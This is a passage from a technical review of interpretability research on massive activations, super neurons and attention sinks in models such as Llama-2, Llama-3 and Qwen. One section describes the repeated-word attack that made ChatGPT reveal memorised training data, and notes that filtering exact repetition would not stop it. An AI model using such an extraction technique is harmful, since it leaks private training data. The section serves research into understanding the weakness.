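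where $\omega_j$ is neuron $j$'s output vector scaled to length 1, $\alpha_j$ is the score that Mao and colleagues also use to rank neurons, and $o(x^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible next to $x^2$. (The theorem in their main text misprints $\alpha_j$ by using the size of a single output weight, but the proof correctly uses the length of the whole output vector.)

This result holds for every channel of every SwiGLU layer. A spike also requires that a few neurons with concentrated output vectors have most of the total score. In Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 meets this condition because neuron 1417 has almost the entire score. The angle between the predicted output pattern and that neuron's output vector is about a third of a degree.

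For the random sequence that began with "stejně", channel 894 had a value of 8.807 at the first token, and every other channel was below 2 in size. The same channel stayed between −0.8 and 1.1 at the four tokens that followed. The output reached about 400, so if the $x^2$ term produced all of it, the coefficient for the largest spike channel would be

$$\frac{400}{8.807^2}\approx5.2$$

The neuron then multiplies an input of 8.8 by 45, but an input of 1 by only 5.2. However, the theorem describes what happens as $x$ grows without limit, and 8.8 may not be large enough for the other 2,047 channels to be negligible.

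### Testing the gating channel

Mao and colleagues tested whether a large value in channel 894 is enough to cause a spike. They filled the input of the spike FFN with random numbers from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and swapped the largest number into channel 894. Massive activations appeared in the output, but not when the same number went into channel 0 or 1742.

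The experiment used only two comparison channels, but the scores for all 2,048 channels support the result, since no other channel's scores are as concentrated as those for channel 894. The output sizes are harder to interpret. The largest output was about 400 for the widest input distribution tested. The largest of 2,048 draws from that distribution is typically in the thousands, which would give an output in the millions, so the inputs were presumably rescaled in some way that isn't described in the paper.

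However, the large value isn't necessary for the attention sink. When Mao and colleagues set channel 894 to zero at the first token in real sentences, the sink remained, which suggests that the channel isn't the only source of the spike.

A rough calculation shows how the other channels could keep the neuron active. Suppose they contribute as much to neuron 1417's two readings as an extra $r$ in channel 894 would. If $x$ is the value of channel 894, the activation is proportional to $(x+r)^2$ as long as $x+r$ is well above zero, and the gate shuts when $x$ falls below $-r$. The sink was intact at $x=-2.5$ and had collapsed by $x=-7.5$, so $r$ should lie between 2.5 and 7.5. If $r$ is 5, setting the channel to zero reduces $(x+r)^2$ from $13.8^2\approx190$ to $5^2=25$. The spike would then shrink from 400 to about 50, which might still be enough to dominate the first token's vector after normalisation.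 Mao and colleagues don't report the size of the spike at zero, so this estimate is unconfirmed, though it would be easy to check.

The same estimate lowers the coefficient from 5.2 to about 2.1, because the other channels also contribute. It also suggests that the neuron's trigger direction is spread over many channels, of which channel 894 is the most important. Reading the entries of neuron 1417's gate and up vectors would show how much of their length lies in that channel.

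The two accounts differ more clearly at strongly negative values. If SiLU changed nothing, a value of −25 in channel 894 would give $(-25+5)^2=400$, a spike twice the normal size. Mao and colleagues found no massive activations there, because the gate's output was near zero. The formula by Sun and colleagues works for tokens that already spike, which is all they claim for it, but it can't predict what happens when an experimenter reverses the input.

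A high value in channel 894 therefore looks sufficient for a spike but not necessary, and a very low value can prevent one. This evidence comes from one model; for the other five, Mao and colleagues identified the channel and calculated the scores but did not repeat either experiment. They acknowledge that several channels may share the role in some models.

### What RMSNorm adds

Before the spike FFN, RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root mean square, which gives all the vectors the same length. It then multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor, which can make the lengths differ again. A token whose vector is concentrated in channels with large factors ends up with a longer vector than the rest.

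*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes this effect in Qwen3-4B. In the layers before the spike, the first token's vector is about as long as the other tokens' vectors after RMSNorm. In layer 7, where the spike appears, it is much longer, and a larger share of its squared length lies in the channels with the largest factors than for other tokens.

A channel's factor scales its contribution to both the gate reading and the up reading. Doubling the factor doubles the channel's value $x$ and, because of the multiplication in SwiGLU, makes the $x^2$ term four times as large. The value of 8.8 in Llama-3.2-1B already includes the factor for channel 894. An unusually large factor might partly explain why this channel stands out, but Mao and colleagues don't report it.

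The study of Qwen3-4B also removed each part of layer 7 in turn. Without the feed-forward layer, the first token still developed large values in the middle of the model, but they faded in later layers. Removing the RMSNorm before the feed-forward layer left a much smaller spike that lasted through the model. The study concludes that the feed-forward layer creates and sustains the spike while RMSNorm controls its size.

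Removing RMSNorm takes away both the division and the learned factors, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the residual stream is still small at that depth, skipping the division gives the neuron a much weaker input, and an input a fifth as large produces an activation a twenty-fifth as large. Keeping the division and setting all the learned factors to their average would isolate the effect of the factors.

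## Why the neuron fires at the first token and at few others

A super neuron fires at the first token because attention works differently there. Feed-forward layers and RMSNorm do the same thing at every position, and in Llama models position only affects the rotation of queries and keys. But the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so every head outputs that token's own value vector. At later tokens, each head outputs a weighted average of several value vectors.

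The first token's vector therefore depends only on which token it is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* points out that a network without attention could compute it from the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are only 32,000 possible first-token vectors at any depth, few enough to check them all.

### Almost any token will do

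Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position and counted how many developed massive activations:

| Model | Vocabulary | Spike when first | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.40% | 2,477 |
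| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.40% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

Tokens that spike in first position rarely spike at later positions. The few that don't spike even in first position are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. RMSNorm removes differences in length, so the direction of these embeddings is presumably what prevents the spike. A first token therefore also needs an embedding with some property that nearly all trained embeddings share.

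The seven models don't include Mistral-7B, which would probably do much worse on this test. Oh and colleagues found that it spikes at BOS in any position but not at an ordinary first word. A BOS token in the middle of a text can attend to earlier tokens, so the token's identity seems to matter more than its position in this model.

### High variance or a particular direction

Both Li and colleagues and Sun and colleagues start from the causal mask, but they single out different properties of the first token.

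For Li and colleagues, the important property is variance. Suppose the value vectors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$ in some channel. If the attention weights are fixed, a head's output at token $t$ has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(o_t)=\sigma^2\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}^2$$

At the first token, the only attention weight is 1, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 11 tokens has a variance of $\sigma^2/11$, so its standard deviation is about 0.3 times the first token's.

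Using sequences of random tokens in Llama-2-7B, they measured how much each channel varied between sequences at each position, just after the second layer's attention heads had combined their value vectors. The average variation across channels was very high at the first token and fell steeply at later ones. The attention block's output matrix preserved this difference, partly because its weights tended to be larger for channels where the first token varied more. The average rank correlation between weight size and this variation was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In their account, the first token then reaches the feed-forward layer as an outlier and activates the super neuron.

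Sun and colleagues look at the direction of the vector instead. When a token attends only to itself, the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(x_1)=\sum_i W_O^{(i)\top}W_V^{(i)\top}x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector, and $W_V^{(i)}$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. The matrix is the same in every prompt, and in their account it moves the first token towards the trigger direction.

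The path to the spike FFN isn't entirely linear, though. In Llama-2-7B, the first token passes through two attention blocks with a feed-forward layer between them. In Qwen3-8B, it passes through seven attention blocks and six feed-forward layers. The vocabulary probe shows that nearly all tokens end up with a representation that makes the neuron fire, but not which of these steps produces it.

### Turning a later token into a sink

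Li and colleagues tested their account on the token at index 10, the eleventh in the sequence. In the first experiment, they blocked it from attending to any earlier token and left the attention of all later tokens unchanged. The token became a new attention sink in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Cutting a token off from earlier tokens is therefore enough to make it spike, whatever its position. But the experiment doesn't show whether the spike depends on the variance of the token's vector or on its direction. The rotation of queries and keys doesn't affect value vectors, so a token that attends only to itself in every layer has exactly the vector it would have in first position, with the same variance and direction. Given the results of the vocabulary probe, we would already expect almost any such token to spike.

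The second experiment changed the attention output directly. Li and colleagues first computed the average value vector $\mu$ in each layer over many random tokens and positions. They then exaggerated how far the output $o$ at index 10 differed from that average:

$$o'=\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)$$

The larger they made $\lambda$, the more attention the token received, until it became a dominant sink. In Llama-3-8B, they compared $\lambda=30$ with the unmodified model and found the same effect. As a control in Llama-2-7B, they scaled the whole output to $\lambda o$, and no sink formed. They conclude that the size of the variance is the critical factor.

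The control actually counts against that conclusion. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\mu+\lambda(o-\mu)=\lambda o-(\lambda-1)\mu$$

so the two interventions differ only by a fixed vector, $(\lambda-1)\mu$. Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't change the variance. In the first layer where they apply, both interventions multiply the variance across inputs by $\lambda^2$, so a factor of 10 would raise it a hundredfold in either case. Yet only one of them produces a sink. RMSNorm removes any difference in length before the feed-forward layer, which leaves the direction of the token's vector as the difference that matters.

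The $\lambda$ of 30 used in Llama-3-8B is also much larger than needed to imitate the first token. If averaging over 11 independent value vectors shrinks the deviation from $\mu$ to 0.3 times its original size, a factor of about 3.3 would restore it. A factor of 30 makes the deviation about nine times its original size.

A useful follow-up would be to subtract $(\lambda-1)\mu$ without scaling the output. If a sink still formed, the fixed vector would be enough to produce it. Replacing $\mu$ with a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction of $\mu$ matters.

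### What the neuron responds to

Variance describes a collection of vectors, but a neuron receives one vector at a time and responds to its direction. Suppose a neuron responds only to the vertical component of its input. If the input at one position is always horizontal and 10 units long, pointing left in half the texts and right in the other half, the variance is high but the neuron never fires. If the input at another position is always the same vertical vector, the variance is zero and the neuron fires every time.

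The BOS token is a real case of the second kind. Li and colleagues left it out of their measurements because its vector doesn't vary across texts. The super neurons still fire on it, so variance across texts can't be what activates them.

The spread of values within a single vector, another possible meaning of "variance", doesn't explain massive activations either. Mao and colleagues moved the largest value of a random input from channel to channel, which left the spread unchanged, and massive activations appeared only when that value was in the gating channel.

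The drop from the first token to the second is also too steep for averaging alone to explain. In the example sequence from Mao and colleagues, the gating channel fell from 8.8 to 0.8. Even if the second token divided its attention equally between two independent value vectors, the standard deviation would fall by only 29 percent. One sequence is weak evidence, but their other examples also show a spike at the first token and none at the second.

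Some of the evidence for direction comes from Li and colleagues themselves. They used cosine similarity, which ignores length, to show that the first token lines up with neuron 7890's gate vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the first token in Qwen3-4B is concentrated in the channels with the largest RMSNorm factors, which also concerns direction. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a BOS token, so this pattern appears even though different texts begin with different embeddings.

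The two accounts are compatible if high variance is only a sign that averaging hasn't diluted the attention output. The block adds this output to the token's existing vector, so its size can affect the direction of the sum. If the two vectors are at right angles and both have length 1, the sum is turned 45 degrees from the existing vector. If averaging shrinks the output to 0.3, the turn is only 17 degrees. Lack of averaging can therefore move the first token towards the trigger direction, which activates the neuron. This would also explain why sinks weakened when Li and colleagues trained small models with head-wise RMSNorm, which equalises the size of the heads' outputs.

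### Why later tokens don't point the same way

Neither account fully explains why later tokens don't activate the neuron. Each head multiplies every token's vector by the same value and output matrices. If those matrices move nearly all tokens towards the trigger direction, an average of their outputs should point there too, because averaging preserves what the vectors share. For example, if ten vectors have components between 15 and 25 along some direction, with a mean of 20, their average has a component of 20.

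The attention weights must therefore depend on what the tokens are. Yona and colleagues describe how they do in Llama-2-7B. In the first layer's heads, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so the token gives itself a low score and attends mostly to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends only to itself despite the low score and receives its own value vector. Later tokens receive mostly the value vectors of the tokens before them.

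After this layer, first-token vectors and later ones occupy separate regions. Yona and colleagues found that the gate reading of a single hidden neuron, number 912 in the first feed-forward layer, separates them perfectly. The model thus marks the first token one layer before neuron 7890 fires. More precisely, the mark identifies a token with no different token before it, which matters when a text repeats one word.

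This explanation may not apply to other models. Yona and colleagues report that the first attention layer behaved this way only in Llama-2, although the other models they studied also have super neurons that fire at the first token. In Qwen3-8B, the spike appears five layers later than in Llama-2-7B, so there are more layers where the mark could form.

### Full stops and line breaks

In some models, a full stop or line break can also activate the neuron. Sun and colleagues trace this to the scale factors of RMSNorm in the early attention blocks. The embeddings of these delimiter tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of scale factors, so after normalisation they are longer than other tokens' vectors.

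A token's attention score for itself is the product of its own query and key, which both grow with the length of its vector. Its score for another token uses that token's key, so only the query grows. Doubling the vector's length therefore quadruples the token's score for itself but only doubles its scores for other tokens. If a delimiter's score for itself is positive, it can end up attending mostly to itself in several heads, whatever came before it. Its attention output is then close to its own value vector, as it would be in first position, and the following steps bring it to the trigger direction.

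This explains how a token in the middle of a text can behave like the first one, but not why Llama-2-7B usually has a spike only at the first full stop or line break. In the first layer, all full stops have the same value vector, so a second full stop would get the same output whether it attended only to itself or divided its attention between itself and the earlier one. The difference between them must arise later, perhaps in the attention block of the second layer. Blocking a full stop from attending to itself in the early layers would test the explanation. If it is right, the spike should disappear.

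### Long repetitions of one token

A model asked to repeat a word many times sometimes begins to produce unrelated text after a while. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a request could make ChatGPT reveal memorised training data. Yona and colleagues connect this failure to the super neuron, which fires at the repeated tokens.

A theorem explains why. It concerns a text with a fixed beginning of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. As $n$ grows, the vector of the last copy approaches the vector that token would have alone in a text.

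The proof begins with a limit on attention. For a given model, no single token can receive a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is a constant. The $k$ tokens at the beginning therefore receive at most $ke^{\delta}/n$ together, and the rest goes to copies with identical value vectors. If $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, the attention output differs from that of a lone token by at most

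$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. If five tokens came before 1,000 copies and attention were spread evenly, those five tokens would receive 0.5 percent of the weight. A small difference in one layer can cause only a limited difference in the next, so the result extends to the whole model. The proof covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, including the rotation in Llama models.

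The theorem doesn't give the number of copies needed in practice. Yona and colleagues needed 450 in Llama-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The vectors grew gradually with the number of copies, until they were about as long as the BOS token's vector.

The first token has no earlier text to dilute it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested sequences made entirely of one repeated token. The table gives the percentage of heads in which the first token receives a large share of attention.

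| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The massive activations can still be present despite the zeros. In the Llama and Mistral models, every copy of the repeated token has the same vector in every layer, because an average of identical value vectors is that same vector. If the first copy has massive activations, so do all the others, and the attention that normally goes to the first token is spread across them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to each position's embedding, so its first token remains distinct.

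Li and colleagues point out that averaging identical tokens doesn't reduce variance, so repetition fits their account. It fits the directional account equally well, since averaging identical tokens also leaves their direction unchanged.

Repeating some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not trigger the neuron in Llama-2-7B. Yona and colleagues suggest that other factors are involved, but a simpler explanation may be that the runs were too short. By the theorem, a long enough run of a word should behave like the word alone, and in the vocabulary probe 99.65 percent of tokens spiked when they came first. Common English words are unlikely to be among the 113 exceptions. Placing each word first without BOS would show whether it can activate the neuron at all.

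The link between the super neurons and the large vectors is well supported. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the vectors of both BOS and the repeated tokens shrank considerably. There is less evidence linking the neurons to the model's output, mainly a few examples in which the model stopped diverging once they patched the neuron to stay inactive after the first token.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how an attention sink would lead a model to reveal training data. They could check for leaked data only in Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data. Their example from that model is a loose paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, so it could reflect general knowledge of the subject instead of memorisation. They also found that some sequences of similar but not identical tokens activate the neuron, so filtering out exact repetition would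 not remove the weakness.

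## How a massive activation fixes the attention pattern

A massive activation affects attention in many layers because each later attention block takes it as input. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the value that the super neuron writes in the second layer of Llama-2-7B reaches the attention blocks of layers 3 to 31. Each of these blocks turns it into nearly the same key vector, whatever the text, and in most heads the queries match that key.

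### Where the value appears and disappears

Sun and colleagues located the blocks that add and cancel massive activations in seven models. The table converts their block numbers to layer numbers, counting from one. In Llama-3-8B, the massive activations appear in the same layer that Oh and colleagues found.

| Model | Layers | Value appears in | Value cancelled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | feed-forward 2 | feed-forward 31 |
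| Llama-2-13B | 40 | feed-forward 4 | feed-forward 39, attention 40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | feed-forward 2 | feed-forward 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | feed-forward 4 and 5 | feed-forward 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | feed-forward 5 | feed-forward 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | feed-forward 7 | feed-forward 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | feed-forward 7 | attention 40 |

The value usually appears in one step, but in four of the seven models, cancelling it takes several blocks. This is possibly because the cancelling block also receives a normalised vector, which barely depends on the size of the spike. The largest value in Llama-2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If a block always subtracted the average, it would leave 141 behind in a text where the value was one standard deviation above average. That remainder is hundreds of times the median magnitude in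 a middle layer, and later blocks could then remove it.

### What RMSNorm leaves of the vector

Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two massive activations in Llama-2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507. These two values give the activation vector a length of about 2,968, and the other 4,094 channels add almost nothing. Before each attention block, RMSNorm scales the vector to length 64, which divides every channel by about 46.4.

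| Channel | In the stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Larger spike | 2,557 | 55.1 |
| Smaller spike | −1,507 | −32.5 |
| Typical other channel | 0.2 | 0.004 |

After normalization, the first token's spikes are moderate and its other channels are close to zero. At an ordinary token whose channels have a root mean square of 0.3, a value of 0.2 would be normalized to 0.67, about 150 times what the same value becomes at the first token. The information in the first token's other channels is still in the residual stream, but very little of it reaches the attention block.

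Normalisation also removes differences in size between spike tokens. The four largest values in the 2024 paper's example form two pairs, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477, presumably one pair for each spike token. The first pair is more than three times as large as the second, but the ratios within the pairs are nearly equal, at 1.69 and 1.68. After RMSNorm, the first pair has magnitudes of 55.1 and 32.5, and the second has 55.0 and 32.7. RMSNorm preserves only the ratio within each pair, which the super neuron's output weights largely determine.

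Measurements match this arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of spike tokens in Llama-2-7B point in different directions before the spike FFN but in nearly the same direction after it (cosine similarities close to 1). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across inputs from different tasks.

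Li and colleagues measure the concentration with a dominance ratio, the largest magnitude in a vector divided by the mean magnitude:

$$\mathrm{DomRatio}(h)=\frac{\max_j|h_j|}{\frac1d\sum_k|h_k|}$$

In the third layer of Llama-2-7B, channel 2533 of the first token had a magnitude of 1.2568 after RMSNorm. The mean was 0.0048, so the ratio was 262.88. That ratio would be about 5 for 4,096 values drawn from a bell curve, and 4,096 for a vector with a single non-zero channel.

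Even at a ratio of 263, the other 4,095 channels together are not negligible. If their values followed a bell curve, they would make up about 8 percent of the vector's squared length, and channel 2533 would make up the other 92 percent. The second spike channel, 1415, would account for a further part of the squared length. The vector's direction is therefore nearly fixed, but still varies slightly.

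The magnitude of 1.2568 is also far below the 55.1 or 32.5 calculated above, probably because the calculation leaves out RMSNorm's learned scale factor. To explain the difference, that factor would have to be roughly 0.02 to 0.04 for channel 2533 in this layer, which would greatly shrink the spike but keep its direction.

### A nearly fixed key

Let $w_i$ be the row of a head's key matrix that belongs to channel $i$, and let $\tilde h_i$ be the channel's normalised value. The token's key is then

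$$k=\sum_i \tilde h_i\,w_i\;\approx\;\tilde h_a w_a+\tilde h_b w_b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two spike channels. The values $\tilde h_a$ and $\tilde h_b$ hardly change from text to text, and the rows are weights, which don't change at all. The sink's key is therefore nearly constant. If one channel is much larger than the other, the key is close to a multiple of a single row.

Li and colleagues give that multiple as $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. Their derivation includes the learned scale factor in the previous step but omits it here. Their measurement suggests a multiple of about 1.26, roughly fifty times smaller. The difference affects the key's length but not its direction.

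Sun and colleagues report that sink keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions, while a head in Llama-2-7B has 128. Every spike token also gets nearly the same key, so a full stop with massive activations attracts attention much as the first token does. (The rotation of queries and keys in Llama models makes the scores depend somewhat on distance, which this derivation ignores.)

The 2024 paper on massive activations gives an example of a sink in the middle of a text. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B a copyright notice that contained the year 2024. Massive activations formed at the first word and at the token "2", and both tokens received much of the attention in later layers. The sink at "2" suggests that sinks follow massive activations rather than depend on a token being first.

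### Why the angle matters more than the length

One might expect the first token to attract attention because its key is very long, since its vector in the stream certainly is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found the opposite in Llama-3-8B. The first token's key is much shorter than the average key of the other tokens. The score is a product of three things,

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos(q,k)$$

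and the first token has a high score because the cosine is large enough to make up for the short key.

With made-up numbers, suppose a query has length 10. The sink's key has length 4 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query, while the other keys have length 16 and a cosine of −0.25. The dot products are 20 and −40. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$, as the attention formula requires, gives scores of 1.8 and −3.5. If there are 100 other tokens, the sink gets two thirds of the attention.

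The scores in this example follow the pattern that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B in 2024, when they averaged scores over the heads in each layer. In the layers after the massive activations appeared, most scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while the scores for the spike tokens were slightly positive. Because nearly all the other scores were negative, these slightly positive scores were enough to concentrate attention on the spike tokens.

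A long text can still weaken the sink, because every other token gets some of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens instead of 100, the sink in the example would get a sixth of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found fewer heads with a sink in longer sequences, especially under stricter thresholds.

### Which heads attend to the sink

A fixed key attracts attention only in heads whose queries point towards it. For every head in the third layer of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues compared the sink's key with the main direction of the head's query matrix, which is the direction along which the matrix stretches its inputs most. In heads where the two were strongly aligned, the dot product of a token's query and the sink's key was positive for nearly all tokens.

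The second measurement matters more because a query matrix can stretch its inputs along a direction even when half the queries point one way and half the other, which would make half the scores negative. A positive share near 100 percent rules this out. Another token could still score higher than the sink, but the negative scores between ordinary tokens make that less likely. The main limitation is that the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

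Sun and colleagues compared a head that has a sink with one that doesn't. In the sink head, the queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the ordinary keys. In the other head, both kinds of key were about equally far from the queries, and attention depended on what the tokens meant. The comparison is only illustrative because it uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and often distorts distances.

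Sun and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with the same total attention width but different head sizes. If a sink requires the model to keep one key apart from all the others, heads with more dimensions should make this easier. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, 11.0 percent of heads had a sink. With 32 heads of 128 dimensions, 46.0 percent did. The model with wider heads also had larger massive activations, but even the one with narrow heads had spikes of about 1,200. That is probably large enough for RMSNorm to produce a sparse vector, so spike size is unlikely to explain the difference.

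It is less obvious why queries from unrelated words should all point towards one key. GPT-2 has a simple answer, which Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out for the version with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b$ to every query, so every score for token $s$ includes the term

$$b\cdot k_s$$

This term is the same for every query. It is large for the first token because its massive activations are in the channels where the bias and the key matrix together have the most effect.

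To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 excerpts of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the attention that tokens in the second half of each excerpt gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| Key weights for the three massive channels set to zero | 0.367 |
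| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 |

The last two rows are the best direct evidence that massive activations act through a few rows of the key matrix (Ran-Milo and colleagues call them columns). Zeroing these weights leaves the massive activation in the residual stream and removes only its effect on the keys. But 0.367 is still far above the 0.034 that evenly spread attention would give, so the three channels account for only part of the sink.

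Llama models have no query bias, so the shared part of their queries has to come from the tokens' vectors and the query matrix. Li and colleagues' alignment result is consistent with this but doesn't explain how training produces the alignment. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same attention pattern in different ways.

### Lowering the spike and measuring the attention

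If the spike produces the fixed key, preventing the spike should weaken the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B by removing one early feed-forward layer's output at the BOS token. With that output removed, the BOS vector stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors. Before the removal, 85 to 100 percent of heads gave BOS an average attention of at least 0.3. Afterwards, no head at any depth did.

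They describe the layer as layer 0, whereas other groups, counting from zero, find the spike in layer 1. The difference may be only in numbering. If it isn't, removing the first layer's output must have changed the BOS vector enough to stop the next layer's super neuron from firing. Either way, the spike and the sink disappeared together. In models that build up massive activations in several stages, such as Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, one must remove every stage to return the vector to normal.

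The effect was less complete when Mao and colleagues lowered the gating channel in Llama-3.2-1B. The first token's sink score stayed near 0.89, then dropped abruptly to about 0.46.

RMSNorm explains why the score drops in a step instead of gradually. Suppose, for simplicity, that the spike occupies one channel and the first token's other channels have a root mean square of 0.3. A spike of 400 then makes up 99.9 percent of the vector's squared length, a spike of 50 still makes up 93 percent, and a spike of 10 makes up only 35 percent. The spike can therefore lose most of its size before the attention block receives a noticeably different vector. A larger spike doesn't necessarily produce more sinks either. When Sun and colleagues trained a model without weight decay, the spike grew from about 3,800 to 12,300, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent.

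Part of the remaining 0.46 is the baseline from evenly spread attention. Token $t$ can attend to only $t$ tokens, so in a sentence of $n$ tokens the baseline is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac1t$$

which depends strongly on the length of the sentence:

| Tokens in the sentence | Score with even attention |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.11 |

If the sentences had only five tokens, the final score would be about equal to the baseline. With ten tokens, which is more plausible, the score starts 0.60 above the baseline and ends 0.17 above it, so about 28 percent of the excess attention remains. With twenty tokens, 39 percent would remain. Ran-Milo and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only queries from the second half of the text, and it would be easy to repeat the sweep with that measure.

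Some of the excess may come from a sink with a different cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found a sink in Qwen3-4B's layer 7 attention block, which runs before the feed-forward layer that creates the spike. The paper attributes this sink to a direction the first token already has in the residual stream.

Llama-3-8B also seems to have more sinks than its massive activations can explain. The spike reaches the attention blocks of layers 3 to 32, which contain 93.75 percent of the heads, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports sinks in 99.02 percent of heads. At least 54 of the 64 heads in the first two layers must therefore favour the first token without a spike. This seems hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that the first token receives little attention in Llama-3-8B before its vector grows. The 99.02 percent figure comes from sequences of only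 64 tokens, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

The intervention could also cause part of the remainder. Making the gating channel strongly negative closes the super neuron's gate but opens the gates of neurons with negative weights on that channel. Their outputs may be too small to count as massive activations but still give the first token an unusual vector. Setting only the super neuron's activation to zero would avoid this side effect.

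### What changes from text to text

A massive activation fixes the direction of the sink's key and which token many heads attend to by default, but not how strongly they attend to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations appear in the same layer of a given model for every prompt, but the share of heads with a sink varies. In Pythia-410M, some prompts produced much stronger sinks than others, mainly in the middle layers. The sink's key is the same for all these prompts, so the variation must come from the queries and the other tokens' keys.

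Small changes in that strength can have a large effect on a head's output. If the sink receives a share $p$ of the attention, the output is

$$o=p\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-p)\,\bar v$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The sink's own value vector is nearly constant for the same reason as its key, and in Llama-3-8B it is also short. If $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the weight on the other tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.40, eight times as much. A default target could therefore be useful to a head that often has nothing relevant to read, although some models have sinks without massive activations.

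In 2024, Sun and colleagues measured the first term of this sum, $p\,v_{\text{sink}}$, in layers 3, 15 and 30 of Llama-2-7B for four short prompts. Within each layer, this term was very similar across tokens and prompts. The second term still depends on the text, even in a head that gives the first token most of its attention.

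## Whether models need super neurons

Llama-2-7B stops working without its massive activations, but researchers have trained other models that predict text just as well with much smaller ones. A trained model can therefore depend on super neurons even if language modelling doesn't require them.

The claim that these neurons "stabilise" a model has several meanings, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean that certain activations stay the same whatever the text is, that attention has a steady default target, or that training proceeds without breaking down.

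The best-supported claim is that massive activations are nearly constant. In 2024, Sun and colleagues recorded the two massive activations of Llama-2-13B over 100 texts. The activations averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0, about 1 percent of each average's size. An activation of median size averaged −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. This doesn't explain what the massive values are for, since a constant could also be useless.

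### A fixed bias

According to the 2024 paper, massive activations act as bias terms. Llama's layers have no explicit bias terms, and a large constant at the first token could serve the same purpose. The first token is a convenient place to keep a constant because every later token can attend to it. Full stops and line breaks are also convenient because they carry little meaning, so overwriting them should lose little information.

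If this is right, a model with explicit biases shouldn't need massive activations. Sun and colleagues added a learned key and a learned value to the attention mechanism, and the trained model did without massive activations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared several versions of the idea in Llama-style models with 60 million parameters:

| Addition to the model | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first text token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
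|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | yes |
| Learned token in front of the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | yes, at the learned token |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | no |
| Learned key, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | no |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | yes |

A learned key is enough to replace the massive activations, even when its value vector is zero and it adds nothing to the head's output. A learned value on its own changes almost nothing. A learned token, by contrast, passes through the layers like any other token, so the model still has to build its keys, and it still uses massive activations to do so. In these models, massive activations seem to be a way of making a fixed key.

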